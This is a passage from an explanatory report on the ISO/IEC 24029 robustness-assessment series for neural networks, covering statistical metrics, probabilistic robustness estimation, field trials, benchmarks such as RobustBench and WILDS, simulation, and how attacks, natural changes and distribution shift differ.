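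ISO/IEC names vision, speech and robotics as common areas where data attributes are usually numbers, such as pixel intensity or sound amplitude. Part 2 also defines time series and lists abbreviations for magnetic resonance imaging, synthetic aperture radar and graph neural networks. For natural language, graphs and program code, the attributes may not be numbers, and a ball of radius r has no obvious meaning.

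An engineer can replace the ball with a list of permitted changes, such as synonyms for each word or edges that may disappear from a graph. A ten-word sentence with four permitted substitutes for each word has 5^10 = 9,765,625 versions. A computer can run a small network on all of them, which proves or refutes the property without a solver. A twenty-word sentence has about 95 trillion versions, so the engineer would have to enclose them in a larger shape and accept that the result might be inconclusive.

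## How statistical methods measure robustness

When a verifier gives no answer, an assessor can still run the network on a sample of inputs and count the failures. Part 1 describes statistical approaches as the most common way to assess robustness. Their results are reproducible because two assessors who apply the same metric to the same dataset get the same figure.

### The measures in Part 1

Part 1 of ISO/IEC 24029 lists three performance measures for networks whose output is a number: the root mean square error, the largest error, and the correlation between predicted and actual values. The root mean square error is the square root of the average squared error. Suppose a network that estimates an electric car's remaining range is wrong by 1 kilometre on 99 trips and by 30 kilometres on one. Its root mean square error is 3.2 kilometres. If cold weather made it wrong by 3.2 kilometres on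 every trip, the root mean square error would stay the same, but the largest error would fall from 30 kilometres to 3.2.

The list for classifiers is longer. Most of its entries summarise the confusion matrix, a table that shows how many items of each true class received each label. Some are curves, such as the receiver operating characteristic, which plots the share of real cases detected against the share of non-cases wrongly flagged as the threshold for raising an alarm is lowered. Others are single numbers, such as the Matthews correlation coefficient, Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond what chance would produce) and balanced accuracy, which averages the share of correct labels in each class. Balanced accuracy would have revealed the problem with the tuberculosis detector described earlier. Its ordinary accuracy was 94.9 per cent at both hospitals, but its balanced accuracy was 92.5 per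 cent at the first and 72.9 per cent at the second.

None of these numbers measures robustness by itself. For that, the assessor needs a contrastive measure, which compares performance under two conditions.

### Five approaches in the draft of Part 3

ISO/IEC describes five approaches in the draft of Part 3.

| Approach | What the assessor measures | Use of the result |
|---|---|---|
| Performance drop | The loss of performance between normal and abnormal conditions | Pass or fail |
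| Targeted tests | The share of altered inputs that get an unacceptable response | Pass or fail |
| Separability metrics | An estimate of the smallest change that alters a decision | Comparing models |
| Statistical reliability engineering | The probability that a random perturbation violates the property | Pass or fail |
| Curvature analysis | How sharply the network's outputs bend | Comparing models |

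For the three pass-or-fail approaches, the developer has to set a threshold in advance. For the other two, ISO/IEC advises against using the score as an absolute assessment of one model but does not forbid it.

### Performance drops

A performance drop is the simplest contrastive measure. If the face detector at the passport gates finds 980 of 1,000 people in full light and 965 of 1,000 other people in half light, the drop is 1.5 percentage points. With samples of this size, the true drop could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1 to 2.9 points. The draft's rule compares the measured drop with the threshold and does not require a margin of error, so this detector would pass a limit of 2 points even though the true drop could be higher.

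The drop in accuracy is also a poor way to choose between networks. A network that falls from 95 per cent to 85 has a larger drop than one that falls from 70 to 65, but it is more accurate in both conditions. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018) therefore reports two figures for each kind of image corruption. The first is the network's total error over five levels of severity, divided by that of an older network, AlexNet. The second is calculated in the same way from the increase in error over clean images. With both figures, a developer can tell whether a network's error rises little because it handles corruption well or because its error on clean images was already high.

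An average over many corruptions also depends on which corruptions are included. Networks that are robust to one kind of noise are often robust to another, so a benchmark with four kinds of noise and one kind of blur mostly measures robustness to noise. *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (2021) proposes a score for this overlap, based on how closely networks' results on two corruptions correlate.

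### Targeted tests

Developers who understand a perturbation well enough to produce it automatically can test a system's response to it directly. ISO/IEC's main example is CheckList, a method for testing language software that Ribeiro and co-authors published in 2020. The tester alters a broad set of sentences according to a rule and counts how often the system does not respond as expected. One rule swaps neighbouring characters to imitate typing errors, and another adds a random web address to a social media post. Neither change should affect the output. A third rule adds a positive phrase to a review, which should not lower the system's confidence that the review is positive by more than a set amount.

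These tests compare two outputs of the same system, so nobody has to label the sentences. This saves work, but a system passes if it gives the same wrong answer before and after the typing error. The rule that introduces the error can also change the right answer, for example by swapping the first two letters of "unclear" to give "nuclear". A tester who finds a failure rate of 2 per cent should therefore read some of the failures before attributing them to the network.

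A targeted test also counts changes that don't show up in a performance drop because they cancel out in the average, such as when the network's answers become wrong for 50 reviews and right for 50 others.

### Three kinds of dataset

In a formal proof, somebody has to write the perturbation down. In a statistical test, the data can stand in for that description, so a badly chosen dataset can change what the test is about without anyone noticing. ISO/IEC distinguishes three kinds of dataset in the draft:

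| Dataset | Contents | Example for the passport gates | Usual approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | One set of typical inputs | 1,000 ordinary photographs, which a program then darkens | Either of the two above |
| Instance-level contrastive | Pairs that differ only in the condition under test | 1,000 people, each photographed in full and half light | Targeted tests |
| Set-level contrastive | Two separate sets, one normal and one abnormal | 1,000 people in full light and 1,000 others in half light | Performance drop |

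Developers can obtain the data by selecting existing examples, creating new ones, searching a collection for ready-made pairs, or transforming examples they already have. They must document and justify the process, including any program they used.

Paired data are usually worth the extra effort. Suppose the gates miss 20 people in full light and 35 of the same people in half light, with 18 missed both times. The drop is again 1.5 points, but the plausible range narrows to between 0.7 and 2.3 points because differences between people no longer add noise. Pairing also removes a source of bias. If the separate half-light set came from the night shift, its passengers might be more tired or more often wearing hats, and the assessor would attribute the effect to the light. The draft requires only that the condition under test be the main difference between two separate sets, so other differences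 may remain.

For some conditions, though, developers cannot make pairs. One of ISO/IEC's examples is a speech recogniser built for German as spoken in Germany and tested on Austrian German. Few people speak both varieties natively, so the developer will probably need two groups of speakers and should at least match the groups by age and microphone.

### Separability and curvature

The clause on separability metrics concerns the smallest change that could alter a decision. If the correct class leads by a margin g, and a change of size r can never reduce that lead by more than L × r, then a change that erases the lead must have a size of at least

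g / L

L is the Lipschitz constant, in effect the steepest slope in the region. For the two-input network in the previous section, g is 0.5 and L is 2, which gives the safe radius of 0.25 found there.

L is unknown for a large network, so the CLEVER score, introduced in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018), uses an estimate. The procedure draws batches of random points near the input, calculates the slope at each point, and records the steepest slope in each batch. It then applies extreme value theory, which hydrologists use to estimate the worst possible flood from each year's highest water level. Under this theory, such maxima can follow only three families of distribution. As *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) explains, CLEVER fits the reverse Weibull family, which has a finite upper end, and uses that end as the estimate of L.

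The ISO/IEC draft describes the CLEVER procedure but cites the wrong paper for it. The cited paper mentions CLEVER only as a competing method. Its method mixes clean and adversarial images, measures how well the classes separate under the true labels and under the network's labels, and compares the two results. An assessor who followed the citation would run a different test from the one the draft describes.

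CLEVER's result is an estimate and can exceed the true safe radius, even though the draft calls it an estimate of a "lower bound". Suppose one unit adds a very steep slope but switches on in only a millionth of the region. A few thousand samples would almost certainly miss it, so the estimate of L would be too low and the estimated safe radius too high. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) reports Goodfellow's criticism that the approach is unsound for this reason. In practice, CLEVER has often given a "minimum" change larger than one that an attack had already used successfully. Using the score only to compare two networks helps only if it errs by a similar amount for both.

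Curvature analysis assumes that real data fill only a small part of the space of possible inputs. For example, photographs of one face under gradually dimming light trace a curve through the space of all images. The network maps this curve to a curve of outputs, and ISO/IEC reasons that the simpler the outputs' shape, the more robust the network. But a function with a simple shape can still be very sensitive to its input. The function y = 1000x is a straight line with no curvature, yet changing x by 0.001 changes y by 1. The draft therefore sensibly advises using curvature only for comparisons, though even a comparison needs a second measure that accounts for slope.

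### How many samples a claim needs

Statistical reliability engineering grew up around structures such as bridges, where engineers need to estimate very small probabilities of failure. Applied to a network, it needs a probability distribution over inputs, known as the input model, and a score s that reaches zero when the property fails. The quantity to estimate is

p = P(s(X) ≥ 0), with X drawn from the input model

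The two-input network shows how hard this can be. At a radius of 0.251, just above the safe limit, it fails, with y at or below 0.5, when x2 is between 0.249 and 0.25. That strip is 0.001 wide in a range of 0.502, so about 0.2 per cent of uniformly drawn inputs fail. The chance that 100 independent samples miss every failure is

(1 − 0.002)^100 ≈ 0.82

A tester who tried 100 inputs would therefore see a perfect record about four times out of five, for a property that is false.

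If a network failed on 0.1 per cent of inputs, the probability of seeing no failures in n independent samples would be 0.999^n, which drops below 5 per cent at n = 2,995. Zero failures in about 3,000 samples therefore support a failure rate below 0.1 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. More generally, zero failures in n samples support a rate below about 3/n at the same confidence level.

The number of samples needed doesn't depend on how many inputs the network has, which is the main advantage of sampling over proof. Three thousand samples support the same claim for a network with two inputs as for one with 150,528. But the samples have to be independent and come from the input model named in the claim.

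Measuring a failure rate takes many more samples than ruling one out. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) gives the usual rule that estimating a failure probability p with an error of 10 per cent requires about 100/p samples. That is about 50,000 samples for the two-input network and a trillion for a failure probability of one in ten billion.

### Splitting a rare event into common ones

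The draft refers to two papers whose methods avoid this computation. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) adapts multi-level splitting, a technique physicists devised around 1950 to study particles passing through shielding. The technique estimates the probability of a rare event by breaking it into a series of more common events.

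On the two-input network with a radius of 0.251, it would work roughly like this:

1. Draw 1,000 inputs at random and keep the 100 with the lowest y. All of them have y below about 0.598.
2. Copy these until there are 1,000 again, and move each copy around at random, rejecting any move that takes y back above 0.598. The copies spread out over the lowest tenth of the ball.
3. Keep the lowest tenth again, which now means y below about 0.508, then copy and move as before.
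4. Count the failures. About 199 of the 1,000 inputs now have y at or below 0.5.

The estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.199 = 0.00199, which is correct. The random moves also require running the network, so the method gains little when failures are this common. But it needs only about ten rounds for an event with a probability of one in ten billion.

Webb and colleagues tested the method on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Formal verifiers had already shown that 172 of the 500 properties supplied with the network were false. Splitting found a counterexample to each of these, while plain sampling missed eight, even with ten billion samples per property. A typical run took about 3 seconds with splitting and 3 minutes with plain sampling. The method also handled an image classifier with about two million parameters, where its estimates agreed with those from plain sampling.

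In another experiment, Webb and colleagues tracked a digit classifier as it was trained to withstand changes of up to 0.1 per pixel. Its probability of failure fell for changes of up to 0.2, but for changes of up to 0.3 it began to rise again after about 20 rounds of training. A verifier that gives only yes-or-no answers would have been unlikely to reveal this, and the one they used for comparison ran out of memory at 0.2 and 0.3.

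If the true probability were zero, splitting would never stop, so the user sets a floor below which the program reports zero. A reported zero therefore doesn't prove that the true probability is zero. Webb and colleagues add that their method may not suit a system under attack, because an attacker needs only one counterexample, which may lie in a region too small for the method to find.

### A test with a known error rate

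*Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness* (Tit, Furon and Rousset, 2021) turns the estimate into a decision about whether a network passes. The user chooses a critical probability and an acceptable chance of wrongly passing a network whose failure probability is higher. The program keeps a small set of samples, often just two. At each step it replaces the sample furthest from failure with a copy of one of the others, then moves the copy at random without letting it get further from failure than the deleted sample was. The network passes unless all the samples reach failure within a set number of steps.

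With two samples and a critical probability of one in ten billion, a network exactly at the limit takes about 46 steps on average to reach failure. The program allows 64 steps, which keeps the chance of a wrong pass to 1 per cent. If each step takes 40 runs of the network, the test needs at most 2,560 runs. Plain sampling would need about 46 billion runs without a failure to support the same claim. The 1 per cent is an approximation in practice, because making each new sample independent of the one it was copied from would take infinitely many moves.

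Tit and colleagues compared their program with a complete verifier on 225 combinations of network and property from the aircraft collision avoidance system ACAS Xu. The verifier proved 107, refuted 112 and left six undecided. With a critical probability of 10^−50, the statistical test passed all 107 true properties but also nine of the false ones. Tit and colleagues conclude that this limit was still too high. With five inputs, a region that small has the volume of a cube whose sides are a ten-billionth of each input's range. It seems at least as likely that a search with two samples sometimes settled in the wrong part of the domain and missed a larger region of failures. Ten repeated runs gave the same decisions, so an assessor could not have found the errors by rerunning the test.

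On handwritten digits they compared the test with DeepPoly, a sound but incomplete verifier based on abstract interpretation:

| Largest change per pixel | Images proved by DeepPoly | Images passed by the statistical test |
|---|---|---|
| 0.015 | 82% | 99% |
| 0.03 | 62% | 97% |
| 0.06 | 28% | 93% |
| 0.1 | 22% | 85% |

Unless the statistical test errs, the share of images that are stable lies between the values in the two columns. At 0.1 that range is 22 to 85 per cent, so neither method gives a useful answer alone. The statistical test took about a second per image and, unlike DeepPoly, got no slower as the changes grew. It also worked on ResNet50, a standard classifier of full-size photographs, taking about half a minute per image.

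### Later work

Zhao's *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (2025) lists 15 papers that estimate such probabilities, almost all for image classifiers. Much of the progress has been in speed. Webb's and Tit's programs treat the network as a black box, but *Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation* (2023) uses the network's gradients, which show the direction in which the score rises fastest. Tit and Furon's *Fast Reliability Estimation for Neural Networks with Adversarial Attack-Driven Importance Sampling* (2024) first runs an attack to locate failures, then samples mostly around them and corrects the estimate for this uneven sampling. Tit and Furon acknowledge that the method depends on the attack's success and can't handle inputs as large as full-size photographs.

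*Get Global Guarantees* (2025) warns that the approximations in earlier methods can miss failures and so overstate robustness, and it adds a hypothesis test to guard against this. For networks that output a number, *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs* (Levene and Harris, 2026) proposes a measure that suggests, with high probability, an upper limit on the mean squared error under a given amount of noise. *SCARCE* (2026) learns a score from data for failures where nobody can write one down.

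The most important development for a standard is evidence of how much the result depends on the input model. If the error in x2 in the two-input network follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1, the network fails about 6 times in 1,000. With a standard deviation of 0.05, it fails about 3 times in ten million. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar effect in an ordinary image classifier. At a noise setting of 0.1, the classifier kept 62 per cent of its correct labels under uniform noise but only 43 per cent under Laplace noise, which has more extreme values. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) proposes a cautious estimate for cases where the distribution is unknown. The draft of Part 3 requires a critical probability but doesn't expressly require the assessor to state the distribution, without which the probability means very little.

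*Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) extends Webb's measure from one input to the whole distribution of inputs by taking the average, which can hide weaknesses on particular inputs. In Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, the same classifier kept 97.6 per cent of its correct labels on average under uniform noise of up to 0.03. But for about one image in ten, it mislabelled more than 1 per cent of the noisy versions, and deliberate attacks reduced its accuracy to zero.

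### Entropy and dropout

Under reliability engineering, ISO/IEC also includes two measures of a network's uncertainty. The first is Shannon entropy, which for class probabilities p_1, p_2 and so on is

H = −(p_1 × log2 p_1 + p_2 × log2 p_2 + ...)

With two classes, the entropy of a prediction ranges from 0 bits, when the network gives one class a probability of 1, to 1 bit, when it gives each class a probability of 0.5. According to the draft, lower entropy across all predictions suggests greater robustness.

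The toy image classifier from the first section is a counterexample. Its scores for the image are 0.08 for "car" and 0 for "airplane", which the usual conversion turns into probabilities of 52 and 48 per cent, with an entropy of almost 1 bit. If a developer multiplies both scores by 100, the probability of "car" rises to 99.97 per cent and the entropy falls to about 0.004 bits. The network now looks far more robust, but every possible image keeps its label, and the label of this image still changes at a radius of 0.02.

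Low entropy also doesn't imply a correct answer. If a network gives "airplane" a probability of 99 per cent for a photograph of a car, its output has an entropy of only 0.08 bits. Zhang and colleagues call a model "robustly wrong" when its wrong label stays the same under perturbation, and they exclude such cases from their scores.

The second measure, Monte Carlo dropout, runs the network many times on the same input, switching off a different random selection of units each time. ISO/IEC treats a network as robust if its predictions vary little for most inputs. But because the method changes the network rather than the input, the result is at best indirect evidence of how the network responds to changes in the input.

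Both measures can be useful as alarms. The draft allows a system to achieve robustness by handing control to a person when it detects unusual conditions, and high entropy could trigger the handover. The assessor should then measure how many of the network's errors set off the alarm, since confident errors would not.

### Cross-validation

In k-fold cross-validation, a developer divides the data into k parts, trains the network on all but one, tests it on the remaining part, and repeats this until each part has been the test set. ISO/IEC suggests that similar results across the parts indicate a robust model.

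Similar results across the k parts in k-fold cross-validation mainly indicate that the training procedure doesn't depend much on which examples it receives. Freiesleben and Grote count the choice of training data among the things that can vary, so this is a kind of robustness, but it reveals little about new conditions. If no photograph in the passport company's collection shows a hat, all k results can be excellent without any network being tested on hats. Cross-validation also produces k different networks, while customers usually receive another one trained on all the data.

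In the draft, ISO/IEC suggests that a model may not be robust if its performance in leave-one-out cross-validation, where each part is a single example, fluctuates widely depending on which example is left out. This advice is wrong if the developer measures accuracy, because accuracy on one example is either 0 or 100 per cent. Any classifier that gets some examples right and others wrong will therefore vary between 0 and 100 per cent, however stable it is.

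ISO/IEC acknowledges that cross-validation gives only a rough estimate of how well performance holds up, and suggests using it to compare algorithms. Developers can make it more informative by dividing the data by source. For example, leaving out one hospital at a time tests a tuberculosis detector on data from a hospital not used in training.

### Exploring "the entire input space"

ISO/IEC contrasts formal methods with statistical ones, which are not sound but "can explore the entire input space and provide counter-examples". Statistical methods can provide counter-examples, as Webb's experiments show, but they can explore the entire input space only in the sense that a random sampler could in principle draw any input.

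If a network has 100 inputs, dividing each input's range in half gives 2^100 boxes, or about 10^30. A billion samples could reach at most about one box in 10^21. Statistical claims are about a proportion, so they don't require sampling every box, but the boxes without samples remain unexamined. In Webb's and Tit's experiments, the image tests sampled only a small ball around one picture at a time, and the collision tests sampled only the region that each property specified.

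## Field trials, after-the-fact testing and benchmarks

Part 1 covers a third group of methods, which ISO/IEC calls empirical because they rely on experimentation, observation and expert judgement. ISO/IEC presents them as a complement to statistics and proof where those are insufficient or impractical. The passport company, for example, discovered its problem with hats by photographing real people at a gate. Random sampling from a small ball around one bareheaded photograph would have missed the problem, because no sample would have contained a hat.

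These methods are less reproducible than statistical methods. Two people who watch the same gate for a day may disagree about how well it worked. Their observations can still be used in a statistical analysis, and ISO/IEC considers it usually necessary to use both kinds of method.

| Method | Reference answer beforehand? | What the assessor observes | Who judges | What the result supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
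| Field trial | Often not | The system, its users and their surroundings | Users, observers and specialists | Whether the system works in the places and months of the trial |
| A posteriori testing | No | The outputs for chosen inputs | Experts, after the run | How good those outputs are, in the experts' opinion |
| Benchmarking | Yes | Scores on a shared dataset | A fixed metric | How systems compare on that dataset |

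By ISO/IEC's own criterion, benchmarking belongs with the statistical methods rather than in this group, because anyone who reruns a benchmark on the same network should get nearly the same score.

### Field trials

ISO/IEC defines a field trial as a trial of a new system in the actual situations for which it is intended, possibly with a restricted group of users. A note adds that "situation" covers both the environment and the process of usage. A trial can therefore fail because of how people use the network, even if the network performs as it did in the laboratory.

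The bibliography of Part 1, as it appears in the Russian edition (ГОСТ Р, *Информационные технологии (ИТ). Интеллект искусственный. Оценка робастности нейронных сетей. Часть 1. Обзор*, 2022), lists trials of automated border control at Stansted Airport, voice-activated home banking, and programs that advise Irish farmers when to spray winter wheat. It also includes a study by Beede and colleagues (2020) of a Google system used in eleven clinics in Thailand to detect diabetic retinopathy, a form of eye damage.

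In earlier tests on stored photographs, the system had been about as accurate as specialists. In the clinics, nurses photographed the back of each patient's eye and the system graded the picture. Beede and colleagues interviewed the staff and watched them work before and after the system was introduced.

The system rejected 21 per cent of the 1,838 images it received in the first six months. Its developers had designed it to reject poor images rather than risk a wrong diagnosis, and nurses often had to take the photographs in rooms that were not dark enough. Under the trial's protocol, a patient with a rejected image had to see a specialist, which could require a long journey. The researchers later changed the protocol so that specialists looked at the rejected images first. Slow internet connections also caused problems. One clinic lost its connection for two hours and screened 100 patients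 that day instead of 200.

An accuracy figure based only on graded images would not have shown any of this. If a system grades 79 per cent of images and is right on 95 per cent of those, it gives a correct answer for only 75 per cent of all images.

Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues (2022) then measured the system's accuracy in a larger trial, with 7,651 patients at nine Thai sites. There were no reference answers at the time of the visits, so a panel of retina specialists established them afterwards. The system detected 91.4 per cent of sight-threatening cases, while the local specialists who checked the images detected 84.8 per cent. Both correctly cleared about 95 per cent of the other patients. These figures are strong evidence that the system performed well at those sites, but less direct evidence of robustness, because they don't compare results from well-lit and badly lit clinics.

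Nobody in Thailand could choose the lighting or the patients, but organisers of a field trial can regain some control by preparing the site themselves. LNE, the French national metrology and testing laboratory, which also helped draft the series, did this with the agricultural research institute Irstea in the ROSE challenge. Four teams brought weeding robots to plots where the organisers had sown maize or beans together with weeds of their choice. All the teams faced similar soil and weather, so differences in their results were more likely to come from the robots. But a robot that does well on four or five chosen weeds may still fail on a farm with others.

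### A posteriori testing

In a posteriori testing, the assessor runs the system and experts then judge its outputs. This suits tasks such as translation, which have too many acceptable answers to list in advance. It also suits tasks where preparing reference answers would take too long. For example, an assessor evaluating a search engine can't read a million documents beforehand, but a few experts can read the ones it returns.

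An assessor could test a translation system's robustness to typing errors by having it translate 200 sentences twice, once as written and once with errors added. Experts should then judge the translations in random order, without knowing which version each one came from. If they accept 160 translations of the clean sentences and 150 of the misspelled ones, the acceptance rate has dropped by 5 percentage points.

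The experts will sometimes disagree, so at least two of them should judge each output. Cohen's kappa, which ISO/IEC includes in Part 1 mainly for checking the quality of human labels, measures their agreement:

kappa = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of outputs on which two experts agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose each expert accepts 80 per cent of the translations and they agree on 84 per cent. By chance they would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68 per cent, so kappa is 0.5, which means their agreement is only halfway from chance to perfect. An expert who is equally strict with both sets of translations does little harm to the comparison, but one whose standards drift during the day could produce or hide a drop of 5 points.

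The judgements also apply only to the outputs the experts read. The experts have to start again whenever the developer releases a new version, which makes regular retesting expensive. Translation researchers therefore often use automatic scores. The best known, BLEU (2002), counts the word sequences a translation shares with reference translations that people wrote in advance. It is cheap and reproducible, but it penalises good translations that use different words. Developers of language models face the same choice between expert judgement and automatic scores.

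### RobustBench and WILDS

A benchmark avoids repeated judgement because people prepare the answers once. In LNE's REPERE campaigns between 2012 and 2014, for example, research teams built software to name the people seen and heard in television programmes. Annotators labelled the recordings, and the score was based on how many people each team's software missed, reported when absent, or mistook for someone else.

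RobustBench, which Croce and colleagues launched in 2020, ranks image classifiers by their accuracy under attack. One of its main rankings uses CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny colour photographs in ten classes, and allows each colour value to change by up to 8 of 255 levels. A program called AutoAttack tries four attacks on each image and counts the network as correct only if it labels the image correctly under all four. The score is an upper limit on robustness because a stronger attack could lower it, so a score of 70 per cent doesn't prove that the network is robust on 70 per cent of the images.

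Progress on this ranking, which many researchers use, has been slow. In 2024 Bartoldson and colleagues reached 74 per cent, about 3 points above the previous best. The best networks at the time classified almost all unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly. Bartoldson and colleagues predicted that larger networks and more data would raise the score only to about 90 per cent. After showing people the attacked images that had fooled their best network, they estimated that human accuracy would also level off near 90 per cent, because some of the altered images no longer showed the original object. A network would therefore have to give some wrong answers to get a perfect score, which is the same problem as with the hairline fracture.

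WILDS (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2021) is a collection of ten datasets for testing networks on differences that occur in practice, such as photographs from new wildlife cameras or satellite images from later years, rather than on deliberate attacks. In one dataset, a network looks for tumours in microscope images of lymph nodes. The developer trains it on images from three hospitals, uses a fourth hospital to choose between versions, and tests on a fifth. With standard training, accuracy was 93 per cent on new images from the training hospitals and 70 per cent on images from the fifth hospital. The second figure varied by several points between training runs that differed only in their random starting point, so an assessor who trained only one network could have got an unusually high or low result.

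Koh, Sagawa and colleagues found that existing methods for handling such differences did not close the gap. In December 2021 an extension added unlabelled data, intended to help networks adapt, to eight of the ten datasets, but most methods that used the extra data did no better than standard training.

Both benchmarks are useful to someone assessing a product mainly as evidence about training methods. The developer of a hospital's tuberculosis detector can't infer the detector's recall from a similar network's rank on RobustBench, because the detector does not classify photographs like those in CIFAR-10.

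### How a benchmark wears out

Developers who keep testing on the same data start to benefit from luck. Suppose a team produces 100 versions of a network, each of which would classify 90 per cent of all images correctly, and tests them on the same 1,000 images. If their errors are independent, the best version will score about 92.4 per cent. The team publishes that version, other teams build on it, and the scores rise faster than the networks improve.

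The effect may be smaller than this suggests. Recht and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, another widely used image collection, by following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 points on ImageNet. However, the ranking of the networks barely changed, which would be surprising if the top networks had scored well mainly because they were tuned to the old images. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably slightly harder.

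That is reassuring about ordinary accuracy but less so about RobustBench, where developers can also tune a network to the attack. Some attacks in AutoAttack follow the network's gradients, and a developer can make the gradients misleading without making the network more robust. RobustBench therefore excludes networks with certain features that make AutoAttack unreliable, such as random steps, and accepts results from stronger attacks on networks already in the ranking.

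Another remedy is to keep the test data secret. In face recognition tests run by NIST, the US standards institute, companies submit their software and NIST runs it on images the companies never see. REPERE used new recordings for each campaign. Both remedies need an organisation that will keep paying for them.

Even a new benchmark can produce an unreliable ranking. Maier-Hein and colleagues (2018), listed in Part 1's bibliography, analysed competitions in medical image analysis and found that an algorithm's rank generally depended on the choice of test data, the ranking scheme and the experts who labelled the images. So a buyer should be cautious about preferring the first-placed system to the third.

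Tamponi and colleagues want to put benchmarks into an updatable repository, together with recommended practices and sandboxes (supervised settings for trying out systems), because new methods appear faster than a printed standard can be revised. Developers could propose new tests and share what they had learned. The idea is sensible, but somebody would also have to remove benchmarks that are no longer useful, and companies that score well on them would have reason to object.

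### Simulation and ISO/IEC TS 42119-3

Field trials are poor at measuring rare failures. Kalra and Paddock (2016), of the US research organisation RAND, calculated that self-driving cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95 per cent confidence, that they cause no more deaths than human drivers. Human drivers in the United States then caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and applying the 3/n rule from the previous section to that rate gives the 275 million figure. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need more than 12 years to cover the distance, and any major change to the software would cast doubt on whether the miles already driven still counted as evidence.

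Simulation is one way to get more evidence sooner. Part 1 allows testers to use a real-world experiment, a simulation or both. A separate document, TS 42119-3, covers simulation in more detail. The first version of TS 42119-3 that went to a vote, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), describes verification and validation analysis, which consists of formal methods, simulation and evaluation. Verification checks whether a system meets its specified requirements, and validation checks whether it meets the needs of its intended use. Evaluation includes benchmarking, checks of how well a network's confidence matches its accuracy, and expert assessment of explanations.

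The project began in 2022 under another number, TS 17847. Voting on the first draft ended on 12 September 2025, and the draft went back to the committee in October. A second draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 3* (2026), reached the approval stage on 6 February 2026.

The 2025 text contains inconsistencies that needed fixing. ISO/IEC states that the analysis "complements but does not involve testing", then lists user acceptance testing as an example of evaluation. It also defines soundness in two incompatible ways. One sentence describes a sound process as correctly identifying all *valid* behaviours, which a program could do by approving everything. Two sentences later, the text gives the usual definition, under which that program would be unsound.

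The advice on solvers is riskier. If a solver can neither prove nor refute a property, ISO/IEC suggests strengthening the condition on the inputs, the condition on the outputs, or both, but the solver is then testing a different property. The two-input network in the section on formal methods fails at a radius of 0.3 but passes at 0.2, so a user who strengthened the input condition by shrinking the radius from 0.3 to 0.2 would get a proof that doesn't establish the original property. Strengthening the output condition can cause the opposite problem, because a counterexample to the stricter condition may satisfy the original one.

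The passage on simulation is more useful. It deals mainly with machines that act in the physical world, such as cars and surgical robots. ISO/IEC recommends simulation for them because conventional validation alone can miss risks. Developers can simulate a crash without injuring anyone, and they get results quickly enough to use them while they are still changing the design. They can also repeat a dangerous scene as often as they like, change one condition at a time, and test a system without access to all its components. However, they need a prototype before they can use simulation, whereas they can start using formal methods earlier.

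A simulator can supply much of what laboratory tests and field trials each lack. A laboratory test that darkens stored photographs is easy to control but leaves out the geometry of the gate. A trial at an airport would capture real conditions, but the passport company couldn't ask the same passenger to walk through 500 times under different lamps. In a simulator, it could place three-dimensional heads under a model of the gate's lighting and vary the angle, brightness and headwear. Engineers can also connect the real camera and processor to a simulated scene. This arrangement, known as hardware in the loop, would reveal delays and rounding errors that a pure simulation might miss.

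ISO/IEC also says that simulation reduces bias in the results because developers can keep changing the environment. But this only applies to the things they think to change, and they might not have thought of hats. The company should first recreate a small real trial in the simulator and check that the detector misses roughly the same people. If it does, the company has some reason to trust the simulator for similar hats and lamps, but much less for veils or sunglasses.

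## How attacks, natural changes and distribution shift are separated

The face detector at a passport gate receives the same pixels whether a traveller's hat brim shades their eyes because they are cold or because they want to avoid the camera, but the two cases need different tests. Hats worn for warmth are a natural change. Travellers don't choose them with the detector in mind, so the company can estimate how often they cause a miss. An attacker will look for the hat that works best at avoiding detection. Selling the gates to an airport in a colder country causes a distribution shift. More travellers will wear hats, so the old estimate will be wrong even if the hats are the same.

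### Three error rates

These cases correspond to three different error rates. Let f be the network, x an input with the correct label y, and P the distribution that the developer's test data come from:

attack error = P(some delta in S gives f(x + delta) ≠ y)

natural error = P(f(x + delta) ≠ y), with delta drawn from N

shifted error = Q(f(x) ≠ y)

S is the set of changes an attacker can make, N is the distribution of natural changes, and Q is the distribution of inputs in the new place. An attacker needs only one change that works, so measuring the attack error means searching S for one. The natural error is an average, so an assessor can estimate it by sampling. The shifted error is also an average, but over inputs from Q, so the assessor can't estimate it from samples of P without knowing how P and Q are related.

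If S also contains every natural change, the natural error can't be higher than the attack error, because an attacker could make the same changes. It can be much lower. In Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, the image classifier kept almost all its correct labels under slight random noise but none under deliberate attack.

No such inequality holds for the shifted error, because Q can contain inputs that are far from every input in P. In the WILDS tumour data, accuracy fell sharply at a new hospital even though no one had altered the images. Training a network to withstand artificial changes may not prevent such drops. Taori and colleagues (2020) tested 204 image classifiers and found that robustness to artificial changes often brought little or no robustness to natural shifts.

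### In-domain and out-of-distribution robustness

The draft of Part 3 divides robustness into two kinds. In-domain robustness concerns special conditions within the intended domain, such as noise, outliers and rare events. Out-of-distribution (OOD) robustness concerns conditions that typically occur outside the domain and data with a different distribution.

The main example is the recogniser for German as spoken in Germany. Background speech, a cheap microphone and a corrupted audio file are in-domain conditions. So are technical terms borrowed from English, which are part of the language but unlike most German words. Austrian German is OOD. The developer can test Austrian German alone, add Swiss German, or try to cover every form of German outside the domain. ISO/IEC notes that such a test doesn't imply the system is designed for Austrians, but users can learn from it what to expect if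 Austrians use the system.

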